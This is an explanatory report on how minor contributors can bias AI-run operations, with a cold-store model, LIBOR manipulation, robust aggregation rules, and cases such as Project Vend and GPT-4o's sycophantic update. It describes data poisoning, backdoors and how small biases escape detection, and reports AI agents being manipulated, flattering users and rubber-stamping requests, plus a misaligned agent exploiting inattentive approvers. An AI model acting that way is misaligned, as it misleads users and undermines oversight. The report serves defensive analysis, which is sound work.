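# Can minor contributors steer an AI-run operation through small, consistent biases?

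## How minor inputs enter an AI-run operation

In an AI-run operation, such as a shop, warehouse or plant, an AI system makes the routine decisions and people or machines carry them out. The system seldom observes the world directly. It learns from examples labeled by people, acts on sensor readings, and waits for someone's approval before taking some actions. Many of these contributors are low-privilege sources, meaning people, devices or AI agents that may supply inputs to a system but may not command it or change its settings.

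A contributor with little authority can still have considerable influence. Influence here means how far one source, or a group acting together, can move the system's final decision. For example, a labeler with no authority to give orders might call doubtful fruit spoiled slightly too often. If the system learns from those labels, it may throw away slightly more fruit. Each wrong label could pass for an honest mistake, so a supervisor who checked a handful of them would probably not notice a problem.

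### What the AI decides

The AI in charge is often an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as an autonomous system, built on a language model, that perceives its surroundings, keeps track of earlier exchanges, plans and acts toward goals, and changes its environment through software tools or messages to other agents.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a business and gives a fairly exact picture of what an AI agent does when it runs an operation. One agent is in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with one warehouse, a catalog of 1,372 products and 40,000 yuan in cash. The agent chooses products, sets prices, orders stock and sends staff to fill the machines, which costs 35 yuan per machine for each day it is visited. Every morning it receives a summary of cash, sales and inventory,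 and it can query the records for more. It never sees the true demand, or the sales it lost because a shelf was empty. Four of the five models tested ran the business poorly enough to end with less than a simple rule-based program did.

In one real case, Andon Labs, a safety startup, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a leased shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that Luna picks the stock, sets prices and hours, hires the staff, and follows events through security cameras, email and a phone line. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, says the shop has zero human "decision-makers", though Fortune (2026) noted that people still do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock shelves.

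Industrial sites are moving the same way, if less completely. Honeywell now sells a system whose agents simulate a building or plant and coordinate actions across its existing equipment (Climate Control News, *AI platform for facility operations*, 2026). Peachey (2026), in *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028*, reports that more than half of organisations expect AI to make or carry out over a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions by 2028, though companies' expectations about automation can be wrong.

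How much the AI does alone is partly a choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and treat it as separate from capability. They sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver mainly signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. One operation can mix these roles. For example, the AI might adjust the cooling unattended but need approval before destroying stock.

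### Labels, readings and approvals

Labels enter during training. A labeler looks at an example, such as a photograph of a crate, and records the right answer, "fresh" or "spoiled". The training procedure then adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels. The labeler therefore affects crates in the store only through the trained model, but this effect extends to every crate the model judges, including those that arrive after the labeler has left the job.

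Readings enter while the system is running. A thermometer sends a reading, a person or a small program may check it, and the system combines it with others and acts within minutes. A bad reading does its harm quickly and is then out of date, unless the operator also keeps readings for training, as some do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that operators often retrain the detectors guarding industrial plants on data from the running plant, because normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals while that data is being collected can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

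Approvals enter last, after the AI has proposed something. A confirmer is a person or agent who must approve a proposed action before the system carries it out. Luna's first dismissal of a worker went through such a step. The worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab owns the experiment, so it is hardly a minor contributor, but its pointed question shaped Luna's proposal before there was anything to approve.

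Confirmers can fail without being dishonest. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers who have lost interest in the work may rubber-stamp actions. They add that a misaligned agent might exploit this to gradually win approval for riskier actions. A dishonest confirmer also has more influence when the others are inattentive than it would have under the voting rule alone.

### The cold store

A fictional cold store for fresh produce, run by an AI system, makes it possible to put numbers on all three routes.

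Twenty thermometers all measure the air temperature in the store. Each has its own validator, a person or program that checks the reading and may correct it before passing it on. The system combines the twenty values into one temperature using a formula called an aggregation rule, and adjusts the cooling to match. Honest readings have a spread of 0.5 °C. Three of the validators are dishonest, and each adds 0.4 °C to every reading it checks.

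Forty labelers each label 500 items a month, and the operator uses the resulting 20,000 labels to retrain the classifier that sorts produce into fresh and spoiled. Each labeler supplies 2.5 percent of the month's labels. If one labeler mislabeled one item in ten, always in the same direction, that would add 50 wrong labels, or 0.25 percent of the total.

Three of five confirmers must approve before the system can dispose of stock. One dishonest confirmer can neither force a disposal through nor block one that the other four support.

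*Refrigeration under cyber attack* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI have warned of attackers who target unpatched or internet-accessible refrigeration controllers in groceries and cold storage sites. Attackers who gain access could change the temperature and ruin inventory. A better password on the controller would not stop the three validators, because they never touch the controls and only do their assigned job slightly wrong.

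### Why averaging removes noise and keeps bias

The simplest aggregation rule is the mean, which is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. Readings of 1, 2 and 6 °C have a mean of 3 °C. The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. If half the readings are 1.5 °C and half are 2.5 °C, the mean is 2 °C and the standard deviation is 0.5 °C. The honest spread in the cold store is the standard deviation of the honest readings alone.

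Each reading is the true temperature plus an error. Noise is random error that averages zero, and bias is error that keeps its direction. When the system averages many readings, upward and downward noise largely cancel. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the mean is that of a single reading divided by the square root of the number of readings. For twenty thermometers, this gives 0.5/√20, or about 0.11 °C.

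Bias has nothing to cancel against. What survives in the mean is the share of sources that carry the bias times the amount each one adds, here 3/20 × 0.4, or 0.06 °C. Taking more readings from the same twenty thermometers leaves both factors as they were. Suppose the system averages over several rounds, a round being one reading from each thermometer:

| Rounds averaged | Random error left in the mean (standard deviation) | Bias left in the mean |
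|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 °C | 0.06 °C |
| 4 | 0.056 °C | 0.06 °C |
| 25 | 0.022 °C | 0.06 °C |
| 100 | 0.011 °C | 0.06 °C |

The bias is smaller than the typical random error in a single round, slightly larger by the fourth round, and more than five times as large by the hundredth. An operator who collects more data to be safe will get a very precise estimate of the temperature, but it will still be off by the amount of the bias.

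The table slightly overstates the accuracy of the honest thermometers, because it assumes that all their differences are noise. A thermometer beside the loading door may correctly read warmer than the others every day. Such lasting, legitimate differences between honest sources are called heterogeneity, and averaging over time does not remove them either. Bias can also occur without any cheating. If all twenty thermometers came from one badly calibrated batch and read 0.4 °C high, the mean would be 0.4 °C too high.

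The operator can't identify false readings one at a time, because if honest readings follow a normal distribution, about one in five is at least 0.4 °C above the true temperature. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2019) describes the same difficulty when many outside computers train a model together. If each computer holds only a small sample, ordinary statistical error is hard to tell from sabotage. A long record for each validator is more informative, because averaging reduces the random error but leaves the bias, which the operator can detect if it has a trustworthy reference for comparison.

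A shift of 0.06 °C probably does not matter for the produce, because the system only slightly overestimates the store's temperature and cools it slightly too much. A shift of that size matters when a decision depends on a threshold and the true value is close to it, or when errors carry over from one round to the next and add up.

### Outliers and Byzantine sources

Engineers who distrust some of their inputs often use a median or trimmed mean instead of the mean. Suppose five thermometers read 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 7.3 °C, and the last is broken. The mean is 3.0 °C, higher than any of the four working thermometers' readings. The median, the middle value of the sorted readings, is 2.0 °C. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, which also average 2.0 °C.

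Both rules easily handle the broken thermometer because its reading is far from the others. A reading that is 0.4 °C too high usually falls among the unbiased ones, so a trimmed mean will often keep it. The rules can still limit the damage, but their guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

Researchers usually state such guarantees against a much stronger opponent than three validators with a fixed habit. A Byzantine source may send anything, including values chosen to do the most harm, and may coordinate with others. For example, a validator might report honestly all week and then add 5 °C on the day of an inspection. Su and Xu assume that the Byzantine participants know all the data and the learner's program, can collude, and may be a different set in every round. The only help the learner gets is an upper limit on how many there are. A guarantee that holds against this opponent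 also holds against the three validators, because a Byzantine source could behave as they do. The guarantee may be loose, though, since it has to allow for the worst case.

### Three aims an attacker may have

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A labeler who deliberately marks fresh pears as spoiled is poisoning the classifier through a method called label flipping. How such an attack looks from outside depends on the attacker's goal.

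An attacker may want to make the classifier so bad at everything that the store cannot use it. This takes a lot of wrong labels, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal the attack because performance drops so sharply.

A different attacker wants a steady bias in one direction, such as a classifier that rejects a few more crates than it should each week, perhaps because a friend buys the rejected stock cheaply. Overall accuracy may hardly change. The closest match in the taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, which corrupts a model's answers for a whole group of cases, such as all the pears from one grower, and leaves the others mostly unaffected. It requires little knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks, which include subpopulation poisoning, notoriously hard to defend against, and they cite an impossibility result for subpopulation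 poisoning. The match is imperfect because a bias can also be spread thinly over every crate in the store.

The last aim is to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a classifier might judge crates correctly but label any crate with a certain sticker as fresh. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training pictures and changed those pictures' labels, and the classifiers learned to link the patch with the new label.

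This report's question is mainly about the steady tilt, but much of the published evidence concerns the other two aims. Vassilev and colleagues describe the literature on defenses against backdoors as vast compared with that on other kinds of poisoning. Slow attacks on AI agents have also had little attention. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system attacked and the speed of the attack. Of 144 classifications, only nine combined a slow or dormant attack with the upper parts of the system, where agents coordinate, draw on outside suppliers and are overseen. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested slow attacks. Chu did the sorting alone, and the category for attacks that build up over time covers only those that write to an agent's memory, which a biased thermometer need not do. The count shows that there is little research on related attacks, but it doesn't measure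 work on the tilt itself.

In a backdoor attack the trigger is rare, so almost every training example that contains it comes from the attacker, and few honest labels contradict the attacker's. A labeler who tries to bias the cold store's classifier competes with 39 others who see the same sort of pears and mostly label them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues report that subpopulation poisoning needs a number of false examples proportional to the size of the group it targets. The number of examples that sufficed to plant a backdoor may therefore badly understate the number needed to bias the classifier across all the produce.

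## Listing the minor roles and estimating the influence of each

The number of wrong labels or inflated readings needed to do harm depends on where they enter the system and how it uses them. An operator therefore needs a complete list of roles, then an estimate of each role's influence. To build the list, the operator can take each decision the AI makes and trace back every reading, label, message and approval that went into it. This works better than starting from a register of accounts and permissions, which ranks people by authority, so labelers come near the bottom and customers may be missing.

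For each role, the operator then records what one contributor can change, how much weight that contributor has, how many could plausibly act together, whether they see each other's inputs, and what happens downstream. For the cold store, with a few added details about who works with whom, the record might look like this:

| Role | What one contributor can change | Weight of one | Largest likely group | Sees others' inputs? | What happens downstream |
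|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | One reading per round | 1 of 20 readings | 3, who share a shift | Yes, on a shared screen | The system adjusts the cooling within minutes |
| Labeler | 500 labels a month | 2.5% of all labels | 2, who label all the pears | No | The classifier judges every later crate |
| Confirmer | One vote on each disposal | 1 of 5 votes, with 3 needed | 2, from the same agency | Yes, they vote in turn | Stock goes to waste for good |

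A contributor's weight is easy to understate when it is averaged over all cases. Each labeler supplies 2.5 percent of all the labels, but suppose pears make up 5 percent of the produce, or 1,000 labels a month, and two labelers do all of them. Each then supplies half of the pear labels the classifier learns from. If one of them mislabels one pear in ten, only 0.25 percent of the month's labels are wrong, but 5 percent of the pear labels are. The operator should therefore calculate weight for the narrowest group of cases that someone might want to affect.

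People can share a bias without conspiring. For example, three validators who learned the job from the same supervisor may all round up. Validators that are copies of one AI model probably share its faults, so it is safer to count them as a single contributor.

Contributors who can see other people's inputs can more easily hide a bias and use it where it matters. A validator who sees the other nineteen readings can choose the highest value that will not stand out. A confirmer who votes last, after seeing the other votes, knows whether their own will decide the outcome.

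### From weight to influence

A group's influence on a mean is its share of the sources times the bias each member adds, as with the validators' 0.06 °C. The estimate should use the largest bias that nobody would question, and the spread among honest sources is a reasonable guide to its size.

In a vote among five confirmers, one dishonest confirmer changes the outcome only when the other four split two against two. Two dishonest confirmers need just one honest vote to force a disposal through, so the second adds much more influence than the first. The influence of wrong labels is even harder to estimate. No simple formula connects their share to the trained model's behavior, so the operator has to rely on experiments.

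Where the formula is complicated, the operator can measure influence by replaying old records. This means adding 0.4 °C to the three validators' readings from last month, rerunning the system's calculations and counting the decisions that change. A replay misses some effects, because any change in cooling would also have changed later readings.

### What the system does with a small bias

In the simplest case, the bias produces a fixed offset, as when the cold store stays 0.06 °C below its target. The offset lasts as long as the validators maintain the bias.

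The same bias builds up if each round starts from the result of the last. If the operator recalibrates all twenty thermometers each week to match the mean of the validated readings, every thermometer reads 0.06 °C too high after the first week. The three validators then add their 0.4 °C to these raised readings, and the next recalibration brings the error to 0.12 °C. The error reaches 0.6 °C after ten weeks and about 3.1 °C after a year. A store with a target of 2 °C would then be at roughly −1 °C, although no single step was larger than 0.06 °C. Checking one thermometer separately against melting ice would reveal the error.

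A bias can also flip decisions near a threshold. Suppose twenty probes measure each pallet on arrival, the same validators check the readings, and the system discards any pallet whose mean reading is above 8 °C. Without the bias, these means follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so about 2.28 percent of pallets exceed it. The three validators raise every pallet's result by 0.06 °C, which has the same effect as lowering the limit to 7.94 °C. About 2.62 percent of pallets now exceed the limit, so the system discards roughly 15 percent more pallets.

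All the extra discards are pallets that would have measured between 7.94 and 8 °C. Anyone who checked one would find a warm pallet with a reading just over the limit, as they usually would with a correct discard.

The size of the effect depends on where the limit lies:

| Discard limit | Discarded without the bias | Discarded with the bias | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 15.87% | 17.36% | 9% |
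| 8 °C | 2.28% | 2.62% | 15% |
| 9 °C | 0.135% | 0.164% | 22% |

The relative increase is larger for rarer decisions, because a normal distribution falls away faster the further out the limit lies. But the absolute number of extra discards falls from about 15 per thousand pallets at 7 °C to fewer than one at 9 °C. Which figure matters depends on the harm. A friend who buys rejected stock cheaply cares about the number of pallets. If the decision were to shut down the whole store, even a few extra cases would be serious.

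Lowering the three readings by 0.4 °C would be worse for customers. The system would then discard only 1.97 percent of pallets, and about three in every thousand pallets would reach the shops when they should have been discarded.

It would take the operator a long time to notice either change from the discard rate alone. The number of discards varies by chance, and at the 8 °C limit about 7,500 pallets must pass before the extra discards equal twice the standard deviation. This assumes that the operator knows the honest rate exactly and that the produce does not change with the season, so in practice it would probably take longer.

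### The LIBOR case

Banking has a real case with many of the same features. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a daily estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other. Loans, mortgages and derivatives (contracts whose payments depend on some other price or rate) used it to set payments. EURIBOR was a similar rate for the euro. Every working day, an employee at each bank on a panel, called the submitter, entered the rate the bank thought it would have to pay. Each submitter supplied only one of the numbers used to calculate the published rate and had no authority over the result.

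The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, described the aggregation rule in its *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays. The US dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011. The calculation left out the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the middle eight. If a bank's submission was in the middle eight and stayed there, raising it by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) raised the published rate by an eighth of a basis point.

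That was valuable to a trader with large enough contracts. In March 2006 a Barclays trader asked for a low three-month rate and explained that the desk had about 80 billion depending on it. If the sum was in dollars, one basis point over three months was worth about $2 million, and an eighth of a basis point about $250,000. On the day, the submitter told another trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting," meaning 4.90 percent and 4.91 percent.

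Such requests were routine: the FSA counted at least 257 between 2005 and 2009, made by at least 14 traders, and 173 of them concerned dollar LIBOR. One trader set calendar reminders to make them. One submitter confirmed moving figures by one or two basis points to accommodate traders, but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the submitted rates. A second believed market data could justify the figures even on days when requests might have influenced them, and a third denied taking requests into account. The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted and found that about 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 percent were not, and the rest were unclear. It gave no comparable figure for days without a request, and some submissions would have moved in the requested direction by chance.

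Some traders hoped that the calculation would exclude Barclays' submission, because a false submission can move the average even when it is excluded. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) explains this with the Australian dollar panel, where seven banks submitted rates and the calculation left out the highest and the lowest. Suppose the lowest bank instead submits a rate as high as the highest bank's. The calculation still leaves it out, now at the top. But the second-lowest rate, 3.99 percent, becomes the lowest and drops out, while the 4.03 percent rate previously left out as the highest is now included. The average of the five included rates rises by a fifth of the difference, or 0.8 basis points.

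Eisl and colleagues then estimated what such a move could have achieved on each day from January 2005 to June 2012. Their method was a replay. They took the real submissions for three-month rates, set the lowest one, two or three equal to the highest, and recalculated the result. The average changes were as follows:

| Rate | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | One bank | Three banks together |
|---|---|---|---|
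| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 basis points | 1.50 basis points |
| EURIBOR | 43 | 0.17 basis points | 0.54 basis points |

These estimates show what banks could have done and don't prove that any bank did it. They also assume that a bank moved its submission from one end of the panel to the other, whereas the Barclays submitter made changes of only a basis point or two. Each bank had less influence on larger panels, and using the median would have reduced that influence by about another third.

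The banks' influence also grew sharply over time, which the average doesn't show. Before July 2007, three banks acting together could move dollar LIBOR by only 0.16 basis points. From then on, through the financial crisis, they could move it by 2.15, about thirteen times as much, because the banks' submissions were further apart, which left more room for a false one to shift the rate. An operator who estimates influence from a quiet month may be badly wrong about a difficult one. For the cold store, the right spread to use is the one from a hot day with the loading door open.

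Publishing every bank's submission each day did not stop the practice. The highest and lowest dollar submissions were about 12 basis points apart on average, and the banks' ranking changed often, so a shift of one or two points did not stand out from ordinary differences. Eisl and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to prove manipulation from the submissions alone, and investigators relied on emails and phone calls instead. Statistical analysis was more informative over a long period. In *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, Plazzi, Gandhi and colleagues (2019) studied submissions from 2001 through 2012 and found systematic evidence consistent with banks manipulating LIBOR to profit from their own positions. The evidence was initially stronger for the banks that regulators later punished, and it disappeared for all banks after 2010, once the investigations had begun.

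The bias extended across banks. Barclays traders made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, mostly about EURIBOR. At least 21 people at Royal Bank of Scotland took part in misconduct over yen and Swiss franc LIBOR, and the bank colluded with other panel banks and with brokers, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to the bank. An estimate of influence that assumed only one dishonest submitter would have been much too low. Barclays had no controls specific to its submissions until December 2009, so apparently nobody there had treated the submitters as people with influence.

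The traders' messages clearly show that they intended to profit, and the shifts were subtle. Their effect on the published rates is less certain. The FSA showed that requests changed what Barclays submitted, but it described the consequence for the published rates as a risk and did not calculate how far they moved. Some of the bias also came from Barclays managers, who had submissions lowered from 2007 to 2009 to avoid press stories about the bank's health. That is a different problem from minor contributors steering the result.

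British courts have since had trouble deciding when a slanted submission is a false one. Juries convicted two former bankers of conspiracy to defraud, Tom Hayes over LIBOR and Carlo Palombo over EURIBOR. Hayes admitted trying to get submitters to choose figures that would help his trading, but said he sought only figures within the range of rates at which the bank could plausibly borrow. The trial judge told the jury that a submission that took any account of trading advantage could not, as a matter of law, be a genuine answer. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both men's convictions on 23 July 2025 in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*.

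The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. A stated borrowing rate was an opinion, and whether a submission reflected the submitter's real opinion was a question of fact for the jury. The directions to Palombo's jury contained the same basic error. The court did not declare the men innocent, and it said a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes on ample evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025), a law firm's note on the ruling, counts nine convictions from the whole investigation and reports that five more may be unsafe.

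The fine on Barclays rested on the FSA's own rules for firms, so the ruling does not affect it. But the legal problem would be familiar to anyone who manages labelers. Someone who labels every doubtful pear spoiled can defend each label as an honest opinion, and may even believe it. A written rule that forbids any influence from outside interests, adopted before a dispute starts, helps an operator act against this kind of bias.

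### Customers who talk to the AI

Unlike LIBOR submitters, customers often have no official role, and an operator may leave them off the list because nobody asked them for input. In 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, saw what influence customers can have when it let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. The agent, which the staff named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers in the company's chat system. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, who could not change prices themselves but could ask Claudius to.

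Customers talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and then into lowering other people's prices because of those codes. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25 percent staff discount when almost all customers were staff, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but offered them again within days. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

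Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, with newer models, better tools and another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Claudius was supposed to get Cash's approval for financial decisions, so Cash in effect acted as a confirmer. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic observed that they shared many blind spots. For estimating influence, they were therefore closer to one decision-maker than two.

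The business became more profitable, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash. One of the most helpful changes was a simple rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The staff moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius accepted this without evidence and, after more confusion, announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in. A cold store's AI could be tricked in the same way if it accepted one confirmer's word for how the others had voted.

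The employees meant to push Claudius around, largely for fun and partly to find its weaknesses. Persuasion cannot explain all of the losses, because Claudius also priced metal cubes without doing any research. Project Vend is still good evidence that people with no authority can have a lot of influence, but the employees asked openly for what they wanted, so it reveals little about biases too small to notice. It also concerns models from 2025, and later agents may be harder to persuade. Companies have gone ahead without knowing whether they are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that within a year the vending machine had led to AI-run stores and cafes.

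### Users who rate the answers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to how the company combined its training signals. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weight of the signals shapes the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which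 had been holding sycophancy in check.

A single click has practically no weight, and every user may have clicked honestly. The ratings mattered because many users leaned the same way and OpenAI gave their combined ratings more weight in training. An operator who records only one user's weight would miss this, so it helps to record the whole group's weight too, and to ask whether its honest members might share a preference that the system shouldn't learn. In the cold store, shop managers who rate deliveries might all prefer the greenest, firmest fruit, and a system trained on their ratings could start rejecting ripe fruit.

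Most of the checks missed the bias. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, which may be because its fault was pleasing people too much. Some expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results and user feedback were favorable, and later called this the wrong decision. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already acknowledged that the company relied too much on short-term feedback.

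There was no attacker, and the bias was subtle enough to pass the tests, but it became clear within a weekend of use. The model certainly changed, but how much of the change came from the ratings is unknown, because several changes went in together and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Controlled experiments can test what happens when someone corrupts such feedback on purpose.

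### Websites that supply training text

Companies that build language models collect much of their training text from the web, so anyone with a website is a possible contributor. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty text and code to the web crawlers that collect training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the campaign's stated wish to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to an anonymous source, its members work for major US AI companies.

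*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first measurements of the campaign's output. A manual check of a sample found defects in about two-thirds of the code, such as broken logic or misuse of real software functions. Yet nearly all the code passed a public filter for training data, at almost the same rate as ordinary code, because the filter checks a program's form, not whether it works. Much less of the text passed filtering, and one filter removed almost all of it.

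Very little of the campaign's material seems to have spread far. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on, Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from the campaign's own feed for the first half of 2026. AI companies may collect more with their own programs, but the researchers could not see that data. The group behind the campaign also looks smaller than a call to all website owners would suggest. One developer wrote over half of the posts in the campaign's online forum, and most other participants promoted, discussed or questioned the tool.

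The campaign is openly hostile, but its individual documents are subtle and read like normal text and code. Nobody has shown that it affects any model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one to test this. The defects also vary in kind, and errors in different directions partly cancel, as noise does in the thermometers. The campaign would therefore probably need far more material to shift a model steadily one way than a group that repeated the same error. Website owners belong on the list for a cold store that uses a language model, but on present evidence they rank far below the two people who label the pears.

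## Choosing a rule to combine many inputs

Three of the cold store's validators share a shift, so the operator should plan for up to three dishonest readings in every round of twenty. The operator can't tell which readings are dishonest, but can choose the rule that combines them all. Researchers usually study this choice in a simple setting, where a trusted center receives n inputs in one round, up to f of them from Byzantine sources, and combines them into one value that should be close to the average of the honest inputs. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing such rules, calls this problem robust mean estimation.

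In the cold store, n is 20, f is 3, and each input is one temperature. When many computers train a model together, each input is a long list of numbers, one proposed change for each adjustable number in the model. Most of the newer rules come from research on such training, but they also work for thermometers.

### From the mean to Bulyan

A single dishonest, or Byzantine, source can set the mean to any value. If nineteen thermometers average 2 °C, a twentieth can bring the mean to 10 °C by reporting 162 °C. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a dishonest source can do the same to any weighted average in which it has some weight. A simple range check would reject 162 °C, but if it accepts anything up to 30 °C, the twentieth thermometer can still raise the mean by 1.4 °C.

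The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each number in the list separately, so for a single temperature it is the ordinary median. It stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half the sources are Byzantine. With seventeen honest thermometers, the median is the ninth-lowest reading. Adding three very high false readings, however high they are, moves it only to halfway between the tenth and eleventh honest readings.

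The trimmed mean here drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the remaining n − 2f, which is fourteen in the cold store. A false reading is kept only if it lies within the range of the honest ones.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. It equals the ordinary median when each source sends one number, but it can differ from the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each measurement separately, when each source sends several. Suppose three sensors report 2 °C with 80 percent humidity, 3 °C with 90 percent, and 4 °C with 70 percent. The coordinate-wise median is 3 °C with 80 percent, a combination no sensor reported. The geometric median treats each report as a single point, and each point pulls on the result with the same strength however far away it is, so three false reports can't outweigh seventeen honest ones. There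 is no general formula for the geometric median, so a computer has to approximate it in repeated steps.

Another rule picks the input with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this tolerates one Byzantine source but not two. Suppose eighteen honest thermometers read 2 °C, one validator reports 100 °C, and another reports 7.16 °C. The mean of all twenty is then 7.16 °C. The rule picks the second validator's reading because the mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance to the inputs.

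Blanchard and colleagues instead proposed Krum, a rule that ignores distant inputs. It scores each input by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, then outputs the input with the lowest score. The five thermometers from earlier read 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 7.3 °C. If f is 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbors, and the scores are 0.13, 0.05, 0.02, 0.05 and 55.13, so Krum outputs 2.0 °C.

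Krum can still select a Byzantine input, but only one that lies about as close to its neighbors as honest inputs do. Krum also loses most of the benefit of averaging, because it outputs a single input, with all of that input's noise. A variant called MultiKrum reduces this problem by averaging several of the inputs with the lowest scores.

Krum's original guarantee applies only when the honest inputs vary little compared with the size of the true value. If three of twenty sources are Byzantine, the formula in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) requires the spread of the honest inputs to be below about one-eighth of that size.

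El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Bulyan in 2018 to fix a weakness that such rules have when the lists are long. The distance between two lists combines the differences in all their numbers. If a list has 10,000 numbers, each with a spread of 0.5 among honest sources, a typical honest list lies about 50 units from the average. A Byzantine source could match the average in 9,999 places, shift the last number by 50, and be no further away than a typical honest source.

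Bulyan therefore works in two steps, which *FedGraM* (2025) describes. It first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to the remaining inputs, each time selecting the one closest to the rule's output, until it has n − 2f inputs. Then, for each number separately, it finds the median of the selected inputs and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. In the cold store, it would select fourteen readings and average the eight nearest their median. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 sources, so it tolerates fewer Byzantine sources than the other robust rules. This trade-off is not worthwhile for a single temperature, because there is no long list of numbers in which to hide a large change.

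Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, list how the computing work grows for most of these rules:

| Rule | Most Byzantine sources it tolerates among 20 | Work for n inputs of d numbers each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | Grows with d × n |
| Coordinate-wise median | 9 | Grows with d × n |
| Trimmed mean | 9, if it drops nine from each end | Grows with d × n × log n |
| Geometric median | 9 | Grows with d × n, plus more for higher precision |
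| Krum | 8 | Grows with d × n² |
| Bulyan | 4 | Repeated runs of Krum or a similar rule |

Any computer can apply all of these rules to twenty temperatures almost instantly. The differences in computing time matter when many sources each send a long list, because doubling the number of sources doubles the work for the median but quadruples it for Krum.

### How far three validators can move the result

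Suppose the honest readings follow a normal distribution with a spread of 0.5 °C. The three validators could then raise the result by these amounts on average:

| What each of the three does | Mean | Trimmed mean (three dropped from each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4 °C to its thermometer's reading | 0.06 °C | 0.06 °C | 0.06 °C |
| Ignores the thermometer and reports 0.4 °C above the true temperature | 0.06 °C | 0.08 °C | 0.11 °C |
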